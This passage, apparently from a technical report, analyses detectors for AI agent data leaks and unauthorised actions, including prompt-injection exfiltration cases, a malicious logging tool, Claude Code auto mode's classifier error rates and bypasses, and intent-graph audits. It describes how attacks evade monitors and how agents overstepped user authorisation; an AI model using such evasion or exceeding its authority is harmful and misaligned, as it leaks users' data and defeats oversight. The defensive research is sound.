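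The rule misses leaks to familiar destinations such as Teams and Google Forms. It can also miss a leak spread over several conversations. ZombieAgent could save private information to ChatGPT's memory, so reading the data and sending it out could happen in different runs.

#### Output scanning

Output scanning searches the agent's answers for passwords, personal data and other secrets. Reddy and Gujral also suggest flagging long, random-looking strings, which may be encoded data. Output scanning could have caught EchoLeak, because Copilot's answer contained the stolen data, but it would have missed ShadowLeak, where the data left in a tool call. Deployers therefore need to scan tool arguments too.

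A search for plain text misses encoded data. Radware found that the agent's web tool accepted an encoded name and address after earlier attempts with the raw data had failed. ZombieAgent is even harder for a scanner to catch, because no single request carried enough data to look like a secret. To detect the leak, a monitor would have to put the requests together in order.

#### Canaries

A canary is a planted marker, such as a fake personnel record or a password for an account that nobody uses. No legitimate task needs it, so finding it outside the company is strong evidence of a leak.

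An invented name works as a canary only if someone can search the place where it turns up, and ShadowLeak's victims could not search OpenAI's outbound requests. Some other canaries raise an alert when the thief uses them, so they work without the provider's logs. One version of ZombieAgent collected email addresses from the victim's inbox and sent the same attack to each one. If the company had planted an otherwise unused address in that inbox, any message arriving at that address would have been a warning.

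A canary record can reveal only the thefts that include it. An attacker who wants one particular contract will probably never touch the invented record. Detection can also be slow, because the alert may come only when the thief uses the stolen data, perhaps weeks later.

### Whether users would notice

A company without access to the provider's logs might hope that its employees will notice something odd in the agent's answer. In *Will the User Ever Know?*, Lee, Kim and Lee (2026) measured how often the answer contains any sign that they could notice.

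The experiment used AgentDojo, a test environment in which agents work with simulated banking, chat, travel and office tools. Each of the 949 test cases pairs a user's task with an action that an attacker wants, such as sending money or changing a password. The attacker's instructions arrive in a tool result. When the agent carried out the injected action, another model, GPT-4o, judged whether the agent's final reply revealed that action.

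The table shows the results of an attack that Lee and colleagues designed to stay hidden, tested without any added defence. The last column is the third column divided by the second.

| Model | Agent carried out the injected action | Agent did so and the reply hid it | Hidden share of successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 36.0% | 65% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 32.5% | 23.8% | 73% |
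| GPT-4o-mini | 38.5% | 17.9% | 47% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 47.8% | 38.5% | 80% |

Lee and colleagues' explanation is that an agent's reply mostly describes what it did last. They examined 2,087 successful runs of older attacks. In 68% of the runs where the reply hid the attack, the agent had returned to the user's task after the injected action. The injected action came last in 71% of the runs where the reply revealed the attack.

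Attackers can benefit from this with existing techniques. An older attack that comes with AgentDojo succeeded less often on all four models, but the replies still hid between 50% and 83% of its successes. The share hidden depends heavily on the type of attack, though. With a different older attack, LLaMA's replies hid only about 8% of the successes.

Defences had mixed effects. On Qwen, blocking tool calls that do not serve the user's task cut the new attack's success rate from 55.4% to 11.2%, but the share of successful attacks that the agent's replies hid rose from 65% to 96%. Adding a warning to the agent's instructions to ignore commands in tool results left the success rate about the same (56.9%), but reduced the hidden share to 37%.

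GPT-4o's judgements appear reliable. In a sample of 500 successful attacks, it classed 198 as hidden, and two human annotators settled on 201. But the study involved no real users, and someone who skims a reply may overlook an action it plainly mentions. The share of attacks revealed in replies is therefore an upper limit on the share that users would catch by reading those replies.

Qwen completed 90% of its tasks without an attack and only 35% under the new one, so many users would have received a poor answer. Few people would take that as a sign of theft. The tests covered only single requests, and the four models are older than those that companies were adopting in late 2026, so the rates may differ for newer models. Companies still have no good evidence that their employees can spot leaks.

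### When the logging tool is the leak

An attacker can exploit the fact that a call to a logging tool looks like routine record-keeping. In *Log-To-Leak*, Hu, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested an attack in which an outside attacker offers an add-on that connects to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and includes a tool for saving logs. In the tool's description, the attacker instructs the agent to record each interaction there after finishing the user's task, and the records go to the attacker. The company's own telemetry is not involved.

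The attack targets the user's question, the name of the service that handled it, the service's response and the agent's answer. Hu and colleagues tried it on 555 tasks with five tool servers and four models: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-OSS-120B. In two of the 20 combinations of model and server, the model could not use the tools. In the other 18, the agent made the extra call in 63% to 100% of runs, and 77% to 96% of the fields it sent were accurate. In 16 of the 18, the task completion rate changed by less than seven percentage points, so a monitor that tracks completed tasks would have shown little. The attack also worked in Cursor and Claude Desktop.

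It works only if someone installs the attacker's add-on and the harness permits the extra call. A company that reviews add-ons before use can therefore prevent much of it. Automatic screening of tool descriptions worked poorly. One detector flagged none of 100 malicious descriptions. Another flagged 91 of them, but also flagged 136 of 159 harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 86%. Harmless descriptions also contain instructions for an agent on when and how to use a tool, so they look much like malicious ones.

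The order of the calls is a better clue. A log that preserves this order shows the theft as an extra call after the work is finished, with arguments copied from the user's question and another service's response. Hu and colleagues recommend keeping such logs and having the harness require separate approval before data from one service goes to another. They did not test how well either measure works.

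## Claude Code auto mode: the error rates of a detector in use

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits a programmer's files and runs commands on their computer. It originally asked for permission each time. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these requests and over time stopped looking at them closely. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which automatic detectors check the agent's work so that the user doesn't have to. Anthropic also published error rates, from which a deployer can work out how many of the blocked actions will be false alarms and how many harmful actions will get through.

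### What the two detectors check

The injection probe scans every tool result, such as a file, a web page or the output of a command, before it enters the model's input. If the text looks like an attempt to redirect the agent, the model still receives it, but the probe adds a warning to treat it as suspect and keep to the user's request. Anthropic's post gives no separate error rates for the probe.

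The action classifier is a language model that decides whether to block a tool call the agent proposes. In the first stage, it answers yes or no without reasoning, under an instruction to block when in doubt. Calls that pass go ahead. If the first stage flags a call, the model receives the same input again in a second stage, with an instruction to reason carefully before deciding. Most calls pass the first stage, so only a few need the slower and more expensive reasoning.

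Some calls never reach the classifier. Claude Code lets the agent read and search files freely because these actions don't change anything. It also allows edits inside the project folder because programmers can review them through version control. The classifier checks most other calls, including commands, web requests and calls to outside services.

The classifier's instructions contain more than twenty rules about what to block, such as destroying data irreversibly, disabling logging or sending internal data outside. They also require it to consider what the user authorised. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Anthropic says auto mode would block this, because the job could have belonged to someone else.

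The classifier makes this judgement from the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's own text, which might contain a persuasive excuse for the action, and the tool results, which might contain injected instructions. In Anthropic's tests, including the agent's text and the tool results made the classifier worse at recognising unauthorised actions. Giving it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but it then blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

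If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent found that job in a list or made it up, because the tool results have been removed from the classifier's input.

The classifier can also stop enforcing a restriction. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks attempts to upload code while that message remains in the conversation. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Permission modes*, the restriction can disappear when Claude Code condenses a long conversation. Shah and Kathrotia planted the same kind of fault in their agent runs. For any limit that must hold, Anthropic recommends a fixed rule, which Claude Code applies before the classifier.

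### After a block

When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In an unattended run there may be nobody to ask, and at launch Claude Code ended such runs. According to the documentation as of November 2026, the agent keeps working without the blocked action.

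Claude Code lists the denied actions for the user. A deployer can also save the exact arguments of each one with a hook, which is the deployer's own code that Claude Code runs at a set moment. The deployer can then review these records to count the false alarms. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, the list omits actions that Claude Code blocks because the classifier fails to return a usable verdict.

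The detector's misses leave no such record. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, when injected instructions lead an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call, as with Maria's stolen invoices.

### The March 2026 error rates

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of tool calls. One contained 10,000 real calls from its employees' use of Claude Code. Another contained 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. The third contained 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders.

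| Stages in use | False-positive rate, real calls | Miss rate, overeager actions | Miss rate, synthetic leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage one only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Stage two reviews only the calls that stage one has flagged. It can release those calls but cannot stop any that stage one let through, so adding it can only reduce false alarms and can only increase misses.

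At the rates in the table, stage one would flag 850 of 10,000 harmless calls, and stage two would release 810 of them and block 40. Of 1,000 overeager actions, stage one would flag 934, and stage two would release 104 and block 830. Stage two releases about 95% of the false alarms and 11% of the correct flags. Without stage two, auto mode would block one in twelve harmless calls, and many users would probably turn it off.

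Anthropic found that in most of the misses, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent tries to overwrite the shared history of the code. The request is related to the action but doesn't authorise it. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

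The 17% miss rate for overeager actions is uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases, of which the classifier missed about nine. The 95% Wilson interval for the true rate is roughly 9% to 30%. The interval for the synthetic leaks is narrower, at 4.4% to 7.3%, because there were 1,000 cases, but it applies to leaks that Anthropic generated for the test.

The interval does not include the uncertainty from how the cases were chosen. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. The set omits overeager actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier may do better or worse on those.

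Another Anthropic detector has a similar limitation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Claude assesses its own conversations for misuse. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had marked as potentially harmful. The 78% does not account for harmful conversations that the stronger classifier missed.

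### Why most blocks can be false alarms

As with the mailbox detector, most of auto mode's blocks can be false alarms when harmful calls are rare, even at a false-positive rate of 0.4%. If a company's agents make 10,000 calls and 5 are harmful, auto mode would block about 40 harmless calls and at most 5 harmful ones.

False alarms = 9,995 × 0.4% ≈ 40

Harmful calls blocked = 5 × 83% ≈ 4

Precision = 4 ÷ (40 + 4) ≈ 9%

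About ten of every eleven blocks are false alarms. If 50 of the 10,000 calls are harmful, the classifier still raises about 40 false alarms but correctly blocks about 42 harmful calls, so its precision rises to 51%.

| Harmful calls in 10,000 | Stages in use | False alarms | Harmful calls blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Stage one only | 850 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 5 | Both stages | 40 | 4 | 9% |
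| 50 | Stage one only | 846 | 47 | 5% |
| 50 | Both stages | 40 | 42 | 51% |

The 5 and the 50 are invented. Anthropic does not say how often its agents attempt harmful actions, so nobody can calculate auto mode's actual precision from the published figures.

When harmful calls are this rare, precision depends much more on the false-positive rate than on the miss rate. With 5 harmful calls, precision stays between 8% and 10% for miss rates from 9% to 30%. Doubling the false-positive rate to 0.8% would reduce precision to about 5%. A deployer who wants fewer false alerts therefore gains little from a detector that catches slightly more harmful calls.

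Auto mode can work with low precision because a false alarm usually just means the agent has to retry once. The same detector would be much less useful if every block went to a security analyst, who would investigate ten harmless actions for each harmful one.

The number of blocks is also poor evidence that a detector is working. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But with a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless calls has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.996²⁶ ≈ 10%), so false alarms alone could account for the figure. Gusto would have to check a sample of the blocked actions to find out whether they do.

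### The comparison with human reviewers

In March, Anthropic described auto mode as a substantial improvement over running Claude Code with no checks, but arguably a step back from careful approval of every action. By August, it had evidence that few users approve carefully. Users were accepting 97% of permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks turned off. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans. By November, it was the default for terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan, except at organisations that use Anthropic's settings for health data.

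The main evidence was an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the classifier disagreed. The other two numbers in this table come from subtraction.

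| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Using both would have stopped only six more commands than the classifier alone, raising the share from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers also became less careful as requests accumulated. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

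The gap is far too large to be chance and is good evidence that routine clicking provides little protection. It may still overstate the difference in real work, because the testers had no code of their own to lose. The comparison also covers only misses, so a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic does not report how many harmless requests the testers or the classifier refused in this experiment.

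Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because people who choose auto mode may do different work from those who don't. The sample also leaves out harmful sessions that the safety systems failed to flag.

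Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some successful attacks with Anthropic, which used them to improve the classifier, and kept others secret for a second test. The improved classifier caught about half of the secret attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The secret set makes this result more convincing, since Anthropic could not have tuned the classifier to it. Anthropic does not say whether the improvement led to more false alarms.

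### A stress test with ambiguous requests

The commands in the tester study were clearly dangerous. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead studied requests with a clear purpose but vague limits. The researchers, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich, tested auto mode as it worked in April 2026.

The study used 128 requests for four maintenance tasks: deleting old branches (separate lines of work in a code project), cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. The requests varied in how explicit they were, how many items they covered and how much damage a mistake could do. For each request, a fixed rule determined which items the user had authorised the agent to change. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812". The agent may cancel `job-dev-4812-a` but must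 leave `job-dev-4812-s` running.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked through the requests on simulated systems and attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of these, 142 were unauthorised.

| Actions | Miss rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| 160 that the classifier checked | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| 93 file edits that skipped the classifier | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

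Among the 160 checked actions, the classifier blocked 30% of the unauthorised ones and 32% of the authorised ones, so its decisions were no better than chance. The 32% false-positive rate is somewhat inflated because the agent retried some blocked commands one at a time, and each retry counted again.

Precision was still 55%, since 27 of the 49 blocked actions were unauthorised. That is about six times the precision in the example with 5 harmful calls, even though the classifier in that example was far more accurate. Precision was higher in the stress test because more than half of the actions were unauthorised. A vendor can therefore report a high precision by testing on a set with many attacks.

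#### Why the rates are so different

Part of the explanation is that the classifier lacked the list of jobs, which it would need to tell the user's job from a similarly named one. That list is in the tool results that Claude Code removes. Ji and colleagues suggest that the classifier instead reacts to the scale of an action. It missed 94% of unauthorised actions when the request concerned a single named item and 78% when the request covered a broad group, although differences between the four tasks explain some of that gap.

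The other part is the exemption for file edits. The simulated systems kept their lists of jobs and stored files in the project folder. When the agent could not find the usual command for a task, it often edited the list directly, which auto mode allowed without a check. Such edits accounted for 49 of the 78 misses in the file-deletion task. The agent used the tool it had and was not trying to avoid the classifier.

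In November 2026, auto mode still approved most edits in the working folder automatically. This is reasonable for ordinary source code, since a programmer can undo a bad edit. It is riskier when the files control live systems, because an edit may take effect before anyone reviews it.

In the stress test, when a request concerned live or shared systems, the classifier's miss rate fell from 88% to 75%, but its false-positive rate rose from 9% to 35%. Ji and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm risky actions instead of refusing them, which would make a false alarm less disruptive in these cases.

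Auto mode slightly improved the overall outcome. The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with it and 29.7% without any permission checks.

Ji and colleagues stress that their 81% miss rate is not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work, while theirs deliberately placed permitted and forbidden items side by side. A company whose staff give precise instructions would probably see a lower miss rate than one whose staff often tell an agent to "clean things up".

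The study used one model and ran each request once. Claude Opus judged whether each action was authorised, and a human reviewer agreed with it on 44 of 50 sampled actions. Reversing the six disputed judgements would change the miss rate only from 81.0% to 79.6%. The classifier has changed since April and now runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default, with more information about the code project, so its current rates may differ.

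### The injection test and its limits

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test auto mode against indirect prompt injection. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each and withheld the scenarios from Anthropic. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the coding agent Codex with a comparable automatic review, followed the injected instructions in 5.83% of attempts. OpenAI released a new version of that review shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the figure may be out of date.

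The result provides little evidence about what auto mode itself contributes. With auto mode off and no other safeguards, the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time on average. Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. A test of the detectors would need attacks that regularly succeed without them.

The true success rate for attacks of this kind could also be above zero, even though none succeeded in the test. If all 720 attempts were independent, the rate could be as high as 0.4%, at 95% confidence. But the attempts were ten runs of each of 72 scenarios, and runs of the same scenario are much alike. Counting each scenario only once raises the limit to about 4%.

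Neither limit applies to kinds of attack that the test did not include. A fixed set of scenarios also does not capture attackers who adapt and try again. On another injection benchmark, Anthropic reports that about 0.1% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7, and that the success rate rose to 5–6% after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses. Willison asked for more independent confirmation of the August results.

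Later that month, the researcher Johann Rehberger published a working attack on auto mode that was not in the commissioned test set. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that Anthropic closed Rehberger's report as "Informative" rather than treating the attack as a vulnerability. Anthropic replied that auto mode is a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee, and that the real boundary comes from isolating the agent from the rest of the computer and restricting its network access. Anthropic also says in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and should not replace review of sensitive operations.

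In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt that included an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs. A detector that compares actions with the user's request would find nothing unusual, because the instruction came from the user. By August, Anthropic had added a rule that the classifier should never approve sending secrets or code outside, even at the user's request. It has not reported results for the February prompt under that rule. A network restriction would block the transfer even if the classifier approved it.

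## An experiment that checks each tool call against the user's task

Auto mode uses a language model to judge an agent's actions as they come up. A method that takes less compute is to work out beforehand which tool calls the user's task should need, then compare each actual call with that plan. This applies least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access its job requires. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, Shavit (2026) tested the method on recorded agent runs. It cut attack success from 45.7% to 3.3%, but also flagged 40% of harmless tasks.

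### How the audit works

Before the agent starts, the system makes one call to GPT-5.2 with the deployer's standing instructions, the user's request and the full list of available tools. The model receives no tool results, so injected text cannot add anything to the plan. It returns a graph of expected steps, which Shavit calls an intent graph. Each step lists the tools it may use and can limit their arguments, for example to a recipient the user named. An arrow from one step to another means the second has to wait for the first.

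A fixed program then compares every tool call with the graph, using three main checks:

- The tool allowlist blocks any call to a tool that appears nowhere in the graph.
- The ordering rules block a call if an earlier step it depends on has not happened yet.
- The argument limits flag a call whose arguments fall outside what the step permits.

A blocked call does not run, while a call that is only flagged can go to review. In the figures below, "flagged" includes blocked calls. Two further checks caught less than 2% of malicious calls.

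In one task from AgentDojo, the test environment that Lee and colleagues also used, a user asks who else is invited to a networking event and asks for the guests' email addresses and a summary. The graph contains only calendar and contact lookups. The third call in this table is invented.

| Tool call | Purpose | Audit's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the event in the calendar | Serves the user's request | Allowed, because the graph includes it |
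| Email an outside address | Follows an instruction hidden in the event's description | Blocked, because the graph has no step for sending email |
| Search old mail for a guest's missing address | Serves the user's request | Blocked, because the graph has no step for searching mail |

In the recorded run, the undefended agent obeyed the hidden instruction. The audit would have blocked the email, but it would block the mail search for the same reason.

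### A reviewer that does not see tool outputs

Shavit sends the flagged calls to a reviewer, again GPT-5.2, to recover some of the harmless ones. The reviewer receives the user's request, the graph, the earlier calls with their arguments, the flagged call and the reason for the flag. It can run small calculations, such as checking whether a recipient's address appears in the request. It then releases the call or keeps the flag. If an error occurs, the call stays flagged.

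Like Claude Code's classifier, the reviewer does not receive tool outputs, because they may contain injected instructions. In the networking task, the event's description misled the agent and might affect the reviewer's judgment too. Without the description, the reviewer receives a request for a guest list followed by an attempt to email a stranger.

Some attacker text can still reach the reviewer, because the agent may copy it into a call's arguments. Shavit tells the reviewer to treat arguments as untrusted data, but did not test attacks designed to influence its decisions. Like the classifier, the reviewer cannot verify a value that appears only in a tool output, such as the account number on a bill that the user asked the agent to pay.

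### Results on recorded runs

AgentDojo's developers publish logs of past agent runs. Shavit used the logs of a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which cover 97 tasks. They include one run of each task without an attack and 629 runs with an injected instruction. Shavit used 21 tasks for development and reported results on the other 76.

The evaluation replays the logged calls in order through the audit program, without running an agent. An attack counts as successful if the original agent carried it out and the audit does not flag the first malicious call.

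| Checks in use | Attack success | Harmless tasks flagged | Harmless tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | – | – |
| Tool allowlist | 10.2% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Allowlist and argument limits | 5.5% | 32.9% | 16.2% |
| Allowlist, argument limits and ordering rules | 3.3% | 40.4% | 31.1% |

The allowlist provides about 35 of the 42 percentage points of protection. Its false alarms are hard to avoid because about 15% of the harmless runs used a tool that the graph omitted.

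Ordering rules have the worst tradeoff of any check. They lower attack success by 2.2 points but nearly double the share of harmless tasks blocked, because agents often do the steps of a task in a different order that works just as well. Argument limits lower attack success by 4.7 points. They increase the number of flagged tasks more than ordering rules do, but they don't increase the number blocked.

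The fixed program takes a median of 5.7 microseconds per call. Producing the graph takes 3.6 seconds, once per task, and the reviewer takes about 3.6 seconds per flagged call.

The audit allowed about 11% of the malicious calls. Many of the graph's steps have no argument limits, because the user's request does not determine the values. For example, if a user asks an agent to reply to whoever sent an invoice, an email to an attacker can match the graph. The audit also cannot detect that someone has taken over the user's account, since it builds the graph from that person's requests.

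### Why the reviewer's figures start at 27.6%

Shavit's leanest design drops the ordering rules and exempts tools that only read the user's own data, such as a mail search. An injected search does no harm until the agent sends or changes something, and the audit still checks calls that do either. It also checks web page fetches, because a web address can carry data out, as it did in ShadowLeak.

In this lean design, the reviewer lowered the share of harmless tasks flagged from 27.6% to 21.1%. The 40.4% comes from the full audit and is averaged over three graphs per task, but Shavit tested the reviewer on only one. On that graph, the steps between the two designs were as follows.

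| Design | Harmless tasks flagged, of 76 |
|---|---|
| Full audit | 31 (40.8%) |
| Without ordering rules | 25 (32.9%) |
| Also exempting reads of the user's own data | 21 (27.6%) |
| Also using the reviewer | 16 (21.1%) |

The reviewer therefore accounts for 5 of the 15 tasks that no longer raise a flag, and simpler rule changes account for the other 10.

In the lean design, the reviewer released none of the 226 flagged harmful calls, which is consistent with a true release rate of up to 1.7%. In the full audit, it released 1 of 238, an email search that also suited the user's task. On this graph, attack success, measured at the first step that could do harm, was 3.0% for the full audit and 5.3% for the lean design, and the reviewer did not change either figure.

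### False alarms per call and per task

The full audit flagged 25.0% of harmless calls but 40.4% of harmless tasks, because a single flagged call is enough to flag a task. If each call has the same chance *p* of a false alarm, and the alarms are independent, then for a task with *n* calls:

Chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A detector with a 2% false-positive rate per call would interrupt about a third of 20-call tasks (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%), even though it seems accurate on individual calls. To interrupt only 5% of these tasks, it would need a rate of about 0.26% per call.

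False alarms tend to cluster within tasks. Most AgentDojo runs are three to five calls long. At a false-alarm rate of 25% per call, independent alarms would affect 58% of three-call tasks and 76% of five-call tasks. The measured rate per task is lower, at 40.4%, probably because one missing tool in a graph can cause several flags in the same task. A deployer therefore needs to measure the rate per task directly, on tasks as long as its own.

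A developer can also set the limit on false alarms for whole runs from the start. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) did this in *CURA* for a monitor that looks for failing tasks, not injections, in agents that operate a desktop computer. They set the threshold so that at most 10% of successful runs should trigger an alarm. In their test, the monitor raised an alarm in 6.6% of successful runs and 42.3% of failed runs.

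### Two other detectors that use tool-call records

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, replayed logs of the same GPT-4o agent against five fixed rules, without using a model to check them. Each rule requires an approval before a risky kind of action, such as deleting data, making a payment or sending information out. The rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks and 29.3% of harmless runs. AgentDojo's logs contain no approvals, so the rules flagged every action of these kinds. In banking tasks, they flagged 79% of harmless runs.

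Shavit's lean design, without the reviewer, stopped about 91% of successful attacks and flagged 25.4% of harmless tasks, averaged over the three graphs. The comparison is rough because Kekatos and colleagues included more kinds of attack, but it suggests that comparing calls with the user's request works better than flagging every risky action.

Kekatos and colleagues also tried a narrower banking rule that uses tool outputs and flags a transfer only if the payee does not appear in earlier account records. Compared with flagging every transfer, this rule reduced false alarms from 44% to 24% of harmless runs, but it also reduced detection from 79% to 70% of successful attacks. An attacker could defeat the rule in 94% of the flagged runs by planting one line that looked like an account record. When the rule accepted only payees returned by a lookup that the agent had made, this attack never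 worked, and the false-alarm and detection rates stayed the same.

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) instead learns from earlier runs what normal ones look like, including the order of calls and the source of each argument. A conventional classifier decides most cases, and a language model judges the few unclear ones. In replays of AgentDojo and a newer benchmark, the system blocked 94.3% of successful injections and allowed 95.1% of harmless runs.

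Its false-positive rate of about 5% per run is far lower than Shavit's, but the classifier needs many labelled examples of both harmless runs and attacks, which a new deployment may not have. Sequeira and Iqbal also built their training data with the benchmarks' own injection tasks, so the detector may do worse against attackers with other goals.

### What a replay can show

A replay gives every version of a detector the same calls, so any difference in the results comes from the detector and not from random variation in the agent. Replays are therefore a good way to compare an allowlist with ordering rules. A deployer with complete tool-call records can also replay its own harmless runs to estimate false alarms before turning a detector on.

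A replay cannot show what the agent would do after a block. It overstates the protection if the agent would have reached the attacker's goal another way, and it overstates the disruption if the agent would have found another way to finish the user's task. *SafeMCP* (2026) argues that replay matches live use when a detector ends the run, but not when the agent can continue.

Live tests give some idea of how agents react. In *RAIL Guard* (2026), agents revised their plans 31 times after safety feedback and never switched to a different unsafe call. This result is encouraging, but the sample is small. In *AgentGuard* (2026), 55 of 300 coding runs lost useful work under a set of guardrails, and the paper identifies agents giving up on feasible tasks as the main remaining problem.

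A checker that performs well on recorded actions may also perform less well in live use. In *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026), the best action checker classified 79.9% of recorded actions correctly. Adding it to a live agent reduced the number of tasks completed unsafely only from 17 to 15 out of 45, partly because the live tasks contained harder cases than most of the recorded actions.

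Shavit ran a live pilot with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The injected text reached the agent in all 20 runs, but the agent never followed its instructions, so the audit had no successful attacks to prevent. The 45.7% starting rate therefore describes an older agent that was easier to mislead. The pilot is also weak evidence that current agents are safe, because it used a well-known attack text. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) say in *AgentDyn* that many newer models have probably trained on that text.

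AgentDojo also favours plans made in advance, since only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. One of its built-in defences, the tool filter, has a model choose the relevant tools before the agent starts, much like Shavit's allowlist. In live AgentDojo runs on Shavit's 76 test tasks, the filter reduced attack success to 6.5%, and GPT-4o completed about as many harmless tasks as before. Li and colleagues tested the filter on 60 open-ended tasks, where the agent discovers some of the necessary steps only as it works. GPT-4o's completion rate without attacks fell from 53.3% to 8.3% because the filter removed tools that the agent later needed. Shavit's allowlist would probably raise many more false alarms on such tasks than it did on AgentDojo.

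## Salesforce Agentforce: finding misuse from what agents do

Salesforce sells software in which companies keep records of their customers, sales and support cases. Its Agentforce platform lets those companies build AI agents that use the records. Whatever people write to these agents is those companies' data, so Salesforce's security staff may not read it. They look for misuse in the agents' database queries, whereas Shavit's audit starts from the text of the user's request.

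Rittinghouse and Huang (2026), in *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, described the system on 4 March 2026 at [un]prompted, a conference for AI security practitioners in San Francisco. Both are security data scientists at Salesforce. A summary of the transcript of *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts* gives these daily figures:

- about 1.8 million prompts
- 55,000 customer organisations monitored
- more than 12,000 active agents
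- fewer than 30 alerts that need investigation

That is about 150 prompts per active agent. If each agent belongs to a single organisation, roughly three-quarters of the 55,000 organisations had no active agent on a typical day.

### Three baselines

Each company designs its own agents, so Salesforce cannot write one list of suspicious actions for all of them. A query that reads 5,000 records may be part of a quarterly report at one company and a leak of the customer list at another. The agent has permission to run the query in both cases, so a permission check doesn't catch the leak. A filter on the conversation's wording may miss it too, because a harmless-looking prompt can lead an agent to query far more data than the user needs.

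The system therefore compares each session with three baselines, which are statistical records of how the user, the agent and the organisation have behaved in the past. Security teams have long used baselines for people. According to Rittinghouse and Huang, adding one for the agent produces substantially fewer false alarms than using a user baseline alone, because an agent's work is narrower and more predictable than a person's.

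A session that is unusual for the user, the agent and the organisation gets a higher priority, on the reasoning that three deviations seldom coincide by chance. But all three baselines score the same session, which weakens this reasoning. One very large query will probably deviate from all three, whether or not anyone meant harm.

The main features, meaning the quantities the system measures, describe how much data a session reads and what kind of data it is.

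| Feature | What an unusual value may mean |
|---|---|
| Number of database queries in the session | The agent is collecting more than its task needs |
| Share of the available data that the session reads | Someone is copying the whole customer list instead of looking up one customer |
| Rarity of the fields | The agent is reading data that agents seldom use, or that it has never used before |
| Sensitivity of the fields | The session reaches fields marked as personal data |

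### A worked deviation score

For each feature, the system measures how far a session is from the baseline in standard deviations, a measure of how much a quantity usually varies around its average. Salesforce's *Forensic Behavioral Analysis*, a guide for customers who want to build similar checks, uses the example of an invented employee, Emma Martin, who plans to take data to a competitor. Her account reads an average of 99 rows a day, with a standard deviation of 36.44, but on 2 March it reads 4,151 rows.

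Deviation score = (today's rows − average rows) ÷ standard deviation = (4,151 − 99) ÷ 36.44 ≈ 111

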